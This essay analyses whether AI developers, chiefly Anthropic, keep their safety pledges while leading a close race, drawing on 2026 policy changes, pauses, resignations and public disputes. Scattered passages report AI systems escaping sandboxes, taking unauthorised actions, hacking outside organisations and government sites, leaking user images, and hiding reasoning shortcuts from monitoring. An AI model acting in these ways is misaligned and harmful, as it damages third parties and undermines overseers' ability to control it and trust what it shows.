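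### Why the clause may never apply in a close race

It is hard to prove that something will not happen soon when it would happen in secret. Suppose Anthropic has three serious rivals and is 80% sure, for each one, that it will not build a highly capable model within six months. If the three are independent, the chance that none of them will is only 51%. To be 95% sure that none will, Anthropic would have to be more than 98% sure about each. Evidence that good is difficult to imagine when OpenAI and Google are so close behind and every company is testing unreleased models.

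The standard for ending Anthropic's duty to delay is much lower than the standard for starting it. The duty starts only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is safely ahead, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. Uncertainty therefore counts against delay in both cases.

Delay also shrinks the lead on which the duty to delay depends. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and considers a lead of less than three months insignificant. If its rivals keep advancing while it waits, it has to wait five months at most. In the earlier example, where six months of safety work cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 5%, the duty would end after five months, with the risk still at 7.5%.

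The appendix contains two other commitments. The first applies if every competitor that has, or will soon have, highly capable models can make a strong argument that those models are safe. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' protections, and will delay until it does. The second applies if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it but need not delay. The table shows what follows once Anthropic has a highly capable model.

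| Situation | Does the appendix require delay? |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor is close | Yes, until risk is contained or the lead is no longer significant |
| Competitors close, with strong evidence that all are careful | Yes, until Anthropic's protections match theirs |
| Competitors close, at least one of them careless | No |
| Competitors close, and their safety hard to judge | No |

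The last two rows, where the clause does not require delay, describe the most likely situation in a close race and the one that most worries safety researchers. The clause is meant to require delay only when delaying would not let a careless rival take the lead. A reader who remembers only that Anthropic has promised to slow down if it leads would badly misunderstand when the promise applies.

Since April, the policy has also included a statement that Anthropic may pause in circumstances the clause does not cover, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to improve safety. In November 2026, the company held back general releases of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presents the steps announced that month as voluntary and says the company hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does,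 it can reverse them without changing its policy.

### Who decides that Anthropic is in the lead

Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, weighs the evidence about competitors, and judges whether its lead is still significant. It acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its "best judgment". The responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, makes judgment calls about what it means. That officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

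Outsiders have more influence over the first condition than the second. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic removes important information from the public version, at least one external reviewer must see the full text and publish an opinion. Reviewers had examined the threshold before Anthropic declared that it had met it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

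A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so even the measurable condition leaves much room for judgement. To assess the second condition, a reviewer inside Anthropic would need to know what OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies are about to build. An evaluator working inside several companies at once could know some of this, but each company would have to let it use what it learned at the others.

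Anthropic can also change the clause. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it could not drop the clause secretly. It would not, however, have to give advance notice.

The November declaration is some evidence that Anthropic is willing to report an inconvenient finding. But such a finding has milder consequences than under the old policy, because crossing the threshold now brings more reporting and external review but no automatic delay. Anthropic also made the declaration in a document for investors, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits. Both facts made it easier for the company to be candid, but neither would help if it had to announce that it was so far ahead that it must stop.

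### The argument over version 3

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a critic of the change, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with its talk of safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes the third version of the policy because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that a separate framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws, placed no binding limits on the models it uses internally.

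In a long reply to Calvin, as summarized by Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and pointed to a series of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. Anthropic made a better argument in its announcement of the new policy. The company could have kept the old promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it chose to admit, before the promise came due, that it might not be able to keep it. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, because companies that write their own rules can easily comply with them on paper.

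Three of Anthropic's reasons (ambiguous tests, slow governments and unattainable security) would apply to a developer at any rank. The third is weaker than it looks, because even if nobody can secure a model against the best state hackers, a company can still decline to build it, and the promise to pause existed for exactly that case. Impossible safeguards are a reason to rewrite the list of safeguards, but they justify removing the pause only if pausing would do harm. The whole case for removing it therefore depends on the argument about careless rivals.

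The strength of that argument depends on two beliefs: that rivals would continue at nearly full speed if Anthropic stopped, which Gan's model partly supports, and that the world is much safer with Anthropic in the lead than with whoever would replace it. Anthropic may be right about the second, but every developer is inclined to believe this of itself. Calvin's list also includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Anyone who accepts that without qualification can never keep a promise that requires giving up the lead, because they would count losing the lead as a safety failure.

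The timing gives critics another argument. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its latest model had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. The upper threshold in the old policy concerned a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Less than nine months after removing the promise to pause, Anthropic declared that it had met a similar threshold. Because the definitions differ, it is not certain that the old policy would have forced a choice between very strong safeguards and a pause, though it might well have. This sequence of events is consistent with Fearon's commitment problem.

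The revision is what one would expect if the company's incentives had changed and little else had. A change of people does not explain it. Amodei ran the company throughout, and although Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, arrived after the first version, he had recommended the kind of commitments he later replaced in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. There is also little sign that the company's values changed. It kept the promises that were easy to keep and added new ones, such as regular risk reports. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to order an external review and must approve the reviewers. The company removed the promise that could have made it lose its place in the race. Governing parties tend to treat their pledges in the same way.

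Anthropic has moved towards slowing down since then, but mostly by asking for rules that would bind everyone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a proposal for policies on the speed of research as well as on dangerous releases. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the company's filing to sell shares to the public that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. The release pause a month later went further than he had expected, although it did not cover development.

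### Reasons given and positions held

The table lists the main times these developers loosened a written commitment. Each developer's position before 2026 comes from Epoch AI's ranking where Epoch AI names a leader.

| Date | Change | Position at the time | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its explicit ban on military use | Ahead | Clearer rules, national-security work |
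| October 2024 | Anthropic tests less often | Behind | Time for better tests |
| November 2024 | Meta allows American military use of Llama | Behind | Competition with China |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Just behind | Global competition for leadership |
| February 2025 | Google makes safeguards depend partly on other developers | Just behind | Little benefit unless others do the same |
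| March 2025 | Anthropic stops defining the next level's tests in advance | Behind | Needless complexity |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows weaker safeguards if a rival has none | Just overtaken | A rival's release could change the risks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes insiders from a security standard | Behind | Little effect on the risks concerned |
| July 2025 | Meta qualifies its promise of open release | Behind | Safety of superintelligence |
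| February 2026 | Anthropic removes its promise to pause | Close to the front | Careless rivals, ambiguous tests, politics, unattainable standards |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its research threshold and shows full risk reports to fewer staff | Level with OpenAI | Clearer definition, secrecy in a growing company |

No company gave being ahead as a reason for a change. For five of the eleven changes, including nearly all the important ones, companies cited rivals, either other developers or China. They gave technical, administrative or safety reasons for the other six. The change in the last row comes closest to one explained by success. Until July, all of Anthropic's regular staff could read its complete risk reports. Now the company has to give access to at least 200 of them, partly because it has grown so much that it wants to keep sensitive information within a smaller group.

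Stated reasons are weak evidence, because in a close race a company can always blame its rivals. Companies' positions in the race are harder to adjust to suit an argument. One change came from a clear frontrunner, two from a company at or near the front, and eight from companies that were behind. If rank made no difference and the four companies had revised their policies equally often, the leader would have made about a quarter of the changes, or nearly three, which is consistent with the table. The count is rough, because Anthropic logs its revisions in more detail than the others and so fills five of the eleven rows, and because a change to a testing schedule counts as much as the loss of the promise to pause.

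Most of these changes came during a close race. Since February 2024 no developer has held a long lead, so no recent commitments were written by a company that had plenty of time. The best example of a leader is OpenAI while GPT-4 was the leading model, when it was further ahead than any developer has been since. It added two safety commitments, the 20% compute pledge and a first Preparedness Framework with limits on what it would release, and loosened one by removing its ban on military use. But a developer in the lead can also make promises that require little of it at the time, and the larger of these two depended on OpenAI giving up computing power that its own products also needed.

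## What AI developers did, and what their staff reported, near the front

Many written commitments are easy to keep, so what a developer gives up is better evidence of how it behaves near the front. It can lose revenue by withholding a product, or political favour by refusing a government, but it gives up its lead only when it slows its own research. When a company withholds a finished model from customers, its researchers can still use that model to build the next one.

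### What Anthropic gave up before November 2026

Anthropic's first costly delay came when it had almost no customers. It had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race, according to a 2024 profile in *Time*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the market. The race began anyway, which may have persuaded Anthropic's leaders that a developer that is behind achieves little by holding back.

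Anthropic's longest delay near the front involved Mythos, a class of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had the first Mythos model in February 2026 but did not release the class generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners that defend computer systems. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. In October, Anthropic reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at such exploits, so defenders gained only a short head start.

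A purely selfish company might also have waited. If customers had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably a government order. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal through its safety decisions, but thinks that in several cases other considerations, which the public could not see, forced it to make them.

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business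 with defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, and courts disagreed over whether to suspend the label while the case proceeded.

Anthropic held to those two limits in the same week that it removed its promise to pause, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of principle. It lost a powerful customer by keeping the limits, while keeping the promise could have made it fall behind its competitors. The refusal also won it admirers, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

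Anthropic first openly slowed its research that summer. It paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

### The steps of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Amodei announced further delays. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. CyberScoop's *Anthropic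 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models because the programs that detect misuse were not good enough. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Amodei wrote that the pretraining delay, unlike the summer's pause, did not follow an incident. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Those transfers may set Anthropic back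 more than the delay, because researchers who spend a year on monitoring lose that year for capability work.

Estimates of how much time these steps give up differ. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that under the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, then train a better model in January than they could have trained in November.

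The 14-day wait would have a larger effect. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

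If a developer trained a new frontier model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers using the previous model for a little under a quarter of the time, while a 60-day wait would keep them always one model behind. Amodei is therefore asking the government to impose on everyone a limit at least four times as strict as the one Anthropic has adopted alone, as one would expect of a company that believes in the limit and fears being overtaken.

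Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. The staff transfers and the new waiting period make an empty gesture less likely, but neither shows when the company would otherwise have resumed pretraining.

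Investors did not treat the announcement as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reports, and were soon up about 8%, at $98.85. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company had sold them at $83 each in a record offering that valued it at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, an 8% rise was worth roughly $120 billion to shareholders. Investors may have thought an accident would hurt the company more than losing six weeks, or that the new Congress would go easier on a company that restrained itself. The shares had dipped below their offering price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery.

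An announcement that makes a company more valuable is weak evidence of what it would do if caution lost it money. But Amodei could not have been sure how the market would react, and Anthropic could still fall behind a competitor that used those weeks well, even with a higher share price.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Four of the nine items on Nathan Calvin's October 2026 list concerned speed. Anthropic had a team designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and was spending heavily on computing to accelerate AI research. Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. A developer that intended to use its lead for safety would also need some of these resources, but together they look like an attempt to extend the lead.

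Amodei answered that these four items were ordinary business and came before his September call to slow the field. The dates are a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic would slow down while in the lead, because it did not cancel any of the four after the call, and the experimental 14-day wait is a small limit by comparison.

He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three other items better. One was a letter to Congress that blamed a faulty setup rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later backed away from that explanation. Another was a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI laws and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. By 30 November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling",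 with states free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with the new position. The criticism may have changed Amodei's mind, but in the meantime Democrats had also won Congress, after a campaign in which many voters turned against the AI industry.

The remaining concession concerned the comment, made after the White House accord, that nobody can do safety "from second place". Amodei himself contradicts it in a footnote to his November essay, where he writes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, but less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. If so, second place would reduce Anthropic's influence without ending it, and a safety measure that lost it first place could still be worthwhile.

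Amodei also gave Calvin his own list of nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic. They include the Mythos delay, the clash with the Department of War, support for California's safety law, a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He wrote that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against it. These decisions did hurt Anthropic, but only the Mythos delay gave up any of its lead, and another item on the list, its support for export controls, holds back its Chinese competitors. Until the training pause that summer, Anthropic's safety decisions had mostly lost it revenue and caused it political trouble, and had seldom slowed it down.

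### OpenAI while it led

OpenAI is the only recent developer to have had a long lead, and it gave up some of that lead before releasing GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make it safer. It was in more of a hurry with ChatGPT, which it released in the middle of that period and which led Google and others to speed up their plans.

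The race was close by May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Employees told the *Washington Post* that managers had squeezed its safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. The contrast with GPT-4's schedule fits models of AI races in which a wide gap leaves time for care. But GPT-4o was a much smaller advance over existing models than GPT-4 had been, so it arguably needed less testing.

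OpenAI did worse on its 2023 promise of computing power for safety research than it had on GPT-4. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the safety team had never received the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is close to a direct test of whether a frontrunner keeps its promises, because OpenAI was ahead when it made this one and for most of the time it was failing to keep it.

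Changed incentives explain the failure well. The success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 created enormous demand for the chips the safety team needed, so taking the lead made the promise harder to keep. Changes in leadership may also have contributed. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. But Altman ran the company both when it made the pledge and when it disbanded the team.

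### OpenAI's pauses and disclosures in 2026

OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test models (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". That pause followed a series of incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. In one, an agent got round the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. In others, agents entered government websites without permission.

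OpenAI and Anthropic were tied for first place in September, and each had stopped some training within about two months of the other. Their similar accidents explain this better than their rank does. The timing also meant that each company lost less ground by pausing, because its closest rival paused too. The two had not agreed to stop together, but they got part of the benefit of such an agreement.

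OpenAI's most unusual step was to publish its models' pretraining loss, which developers normally keep secret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text before any later training. It is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next fragment. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for models that could solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

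OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that publishing these figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he judged shared safety measures more urgent (Pachocki, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Outsiders used the figures within two days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Nobody outside OpenAI could have measured that acceleration before the figures were published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for publishing them despite a real disadvantage to itself, and quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, telling it that this was "More than Anthropic did!"

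Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits expressed in this measure, and not to pass the first limit until they can monitor their models' behaviour to an agreed standard. Altman and Brockman similarly proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as they became more confident in their safety methods. Neither essay provides for an outside body to check the figures, and each company would measure itself on its own private code.

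Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that different companies' figures are not comparable, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. He cited two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, because OpenAI trained o1 much further after pretraining. The objection is serious, but Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve, twelve days after OpenAI had published its figures. OpenAI was not in the lead, and its openness seems to have prompted Anthropic's.

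### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, six weeks before Pachocki's essay, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the complaint concerned his communication with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

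Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the rules. The accounts are partly compatible, because a company can enforce a genuine rule against people it finds inconvenient. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, since an employee who is unsure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed may avoid them all.

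OpenAI's disclosures suggest that it cared about safety, because they gave rivals useful information about its research that an uncaring company would have kept. Its dismissals suggest the opposite, because they removed three people who worked on safety and risked making others speak less freely. OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic throughout, so a change of rank does not explain either decision.

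### Google's releases and safety reports

Google's clearest failure to keep a safety commitment came when it took the lead. In March 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro topped Epoch AI's ranking, and Google released the model without a safety report, although it had promised governments to publish such reports for important new models. Google published a short one about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments.

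A safety report takes little effort and reveals little to competitors, so Google's delay looks like weaker evidence of changed incentives than a broken promise to pause would be. OpenAI, which Google had just overtaken, released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier. Since the company that gained the lead and the company that lost it neglected the same duty within a few weeks of each other, a crowded release schedule is a better explanation than the lead.

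Google's later reporting was more candid. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google disclosed that in one training run it had accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning. Google does not normally penalise what a model writes there. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The finding could help other developers avoid the same error, and Google gained nothing obvious by publishing it.

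Google has publicly delayed its work less than OpenAI and Anthropic have. Nolan counted only those two among the leading developers that had revealed training pauses by early September, although CyberScoop lists Google's models among those that escaped their test environments over the summer. That autumn, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon about three weeks apart. It may have slowed some internal work without announcing it.

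### Why people left

In late August 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR. "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety," Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. OpenAI had the worse accident that summer, when hundreds of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but Benton attributes Anthropic's better record partly to luck. Many of Benton's former colleagues felt trapped between continuing work that might help cause a disaster and stopping, which would let less careful people take over.

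Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused AI companies of recklessly rushing to build superintelligent systems that improve themselves, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling such systems (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

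David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's complaint carries weight because whoever writes those reports sees both the test results and how managers want to present them. But the word "broken" doesn't specify which decisions went wrong, and OpenAI had paused its training only weeks before.

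*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Anthropic's priorities changed. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024 and rose to lead a team that built tools for its researchers. According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh thinks safety policies such as the promise to pause also gave way to competition, and says the bar for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind seemed very high.

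These aims grew as Anthropic's rank rose, which fits the idea that success changes a company. They also grew as AI became more powerful and the race became closer, so the account does not separate the effect of rank from that of these other changes. Zarkesh cannot have seen the earliest stage directly, because it ended before October 2024.

### Why believing oneself the safest favours staying ahead

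Zarkesh does not think Anthropic's leaders stopped caring, and credits Amodei with immense concern for the world. In Zarkesh's account, the problem begins with a sincere belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. If that is true, keeping Anthropic ahead helps everyone, so staying ahead becomes a duty, and a safety measure that would make it lose the lead seems to harm the people it is meant to protect.

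Anthropic justifies its speed partly by its distrust of whoever else would lead, so its case for racing weakens if it thinks better of OpenAI. Zarkesh thinks this gives the whole company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its rivals. Individual employees feel it too, because people who took the job to do good do not want to find that their work made things worse. Zarkesh did not recognise the full extent of this bias until after leaving.

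An invented calculation shows how much depends on the opinion of rivals. One of the readers of StanislavKrym's post suggested that a developer might expect things to go well 80% of the time if it builds superintelligence first, and only 60% of the time if someone else does. Suppose that the company and one rival are equally likely to be first, and that a safety measure would raise the company's own figure to 82% but cut its chance of being first to 40%. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

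without the measure: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%

with the measure: 0.4 × 82% + 0.6 × 60% = 68.8%.

A company that cared only about the outcome for the world would reject the measure, but it would accept if it thought the rival had more than a 72% chance of managing things well. Nobody can measure that chance, and the company has a motive to underestimate it. If the rival's leaders make the same calculation, neither company adopts the measure, even though each would be safer with it.

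Zarkesh's mechanism does not fit neatly under changed values or changed incentives. The company's leaders want what they always wanted, and the rewards may be the same, but they have come to believe what suits the company. They resemble the overconfident leader in the earlier example, except that they underestimate their rivals' care rather than the danger of their own system. The mechanism also does not require a lead, since the leaders of a company in second place can feel the same duty to catch up. But a company in front has more to lose, so the argument applies to more of its decisions.

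### The race-to-the-top answer

Amodei rejects the idea that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In a Race to the Top, Anthropic's lead is valuable because it changes what rivals do, and that value doesn't depend on distrusting them. If the strategy works, rivals become more careful, so there should be less and less reason to fear their taking the lead.

The events of late 2026 give this some support. OpenAI's chief scientist linked to Amodei's September essay when explaining why he was publishing the company's loss figures, and Altman and Brockman called for limits within hours of Amodei's second essay. Earlier, other developers had adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did. But OpenAI was also under pressure from its own accidents and a hostile incoming Congress, so it might have acted without Anthropic's example.

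Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the Race to the Top, and that its example encourages rivals to do both. He believes the standards at the top are still far too low, which would make this a bad tradeoff. Zarkesh similarly argues that Anthropic has sped up the field by advancing the frontier, adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese companies better models to copy. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. He and his critics therefore disagree about how much Anthropic speeds up the field and how much it raises safety standards, and nobody has measured either effect.

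Their disagreement would be easier to judge if Anthropic had to choose between an effective common limit that left it worse off than a competitor and a limit that favoured its own position. Zarkesh predicted on 26 November that Anthropic would find it hard to support a mechanism that disadvantaged it, and that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any proposal. Eight days later, Kaplan made reasonable arguments against OpenAI's proposal. This only weakly supports the prediction, because Kaplan's arguments were also sound and an unbiased scientist would have raised them too. Zarkesh had made a similar technical point about loss in the same letter, and suspected that OpenAI might favour a measure that suited OpenAI.

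### The statement against Anthropic's safety branding

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it races to build the self-improving AI it warns about. They write that the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal.

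The people who signed disagree widely about the danger of AI. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for AI to go faster. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed. The signatories can still agree that a company's image does not match its behaviour, but some object to the safety claims and others to the race to build AI.

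A thousand signatures add little evidence about Anthropic's conduct, since most of the signatories have never worked there and rely on the public record. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but the statement is unfair to say it did so quietly, because Anthropic published the largest change along with its reasons. The charge that it profits from its safety reputation is better founded, since Amodei himself says that responsible practices attract recruits and customers. This gives Anthropic a stronger commercial reason to keep the practices people can see than the ones they can't.

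### What leavers can and cannot show

Former employees can report things outsiders can't otherwise learn, such as which arguments won in meetings or how managers reacted when a test went badly. Zarkesh's remark about the high bar for decisions that risked the company falling behind is evidence of this kind. Benton and Coxon know more about AI than most people, but their statements about extinction are not evidence of this kind, because they could not have learned how an unbuilt system will behave by working at Anthropic.

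The number of employees who resign publicly is a poor guide to opinion inside a company. Three such resignations could occur if 30 employees were alarmed and one in ten left publicly, or if 3,000 were alarmed and one in a thousand did. The three departures from Anthropic are also not independent evidence, because they came within a few weeks of each other and Benton wrote that Coxon's resignation had prompted him to say more.

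People who stay are biased too. They may own valuable shares, and they have to believe that their work is worth doing. When they agree with those who left, against their own interest, as Hubinger did with Coxon, that is strong evidence. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). So alarm about the race is common among those who have not resigned. But the signatories were asking for a rule that would slow everyone, and signing did not commit their own companies to slow down first.

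Leaving a company can distort someone's judgement as well as clear it. People who give up a well-paid job have a reason to believe it was harmful, just as those who stay have a reason to believe it wasn't. In the three months before writing the letter, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with rival companies' staff, safety researchers and journalists, who have their own shared assumptions. The letter is more persuasive because it gives Anthropic a great deal of credit, including for delaying its pretraining and moving researchers to safety work.

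Former employees can't say what their company would have done in third place, but comparing complaints about companies at different ranks comes closer to answering that. Leike criticized OpenAI in 2024, just after its long lead had ended. Robinson criticized it when it was about level with Anthropic, and Benton extends the charge to every frontier company. An Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had lost prominent staff over safety in recent years. The complaints are much alike, and most of them blame the closeness of the race. If leading alone had corrupted these companies, the people who left should have said more about success and less about the fear of falling behind.

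## Evidence on what makes commitments last

If competition pushes even well-meaning developers to break their promises, good intentions are not enough. Developers and governments have tried to make promises last through public pledges, special governing bodies, outside evaluators and laws. Each of these has to work on a company that no longer wants to keep its promise and may have grown stronger since making it. A leading developer can afford bigger fines than its weaker rivals and lobby harder against whoever is supposed to restrain it.

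### A pledge without penalties

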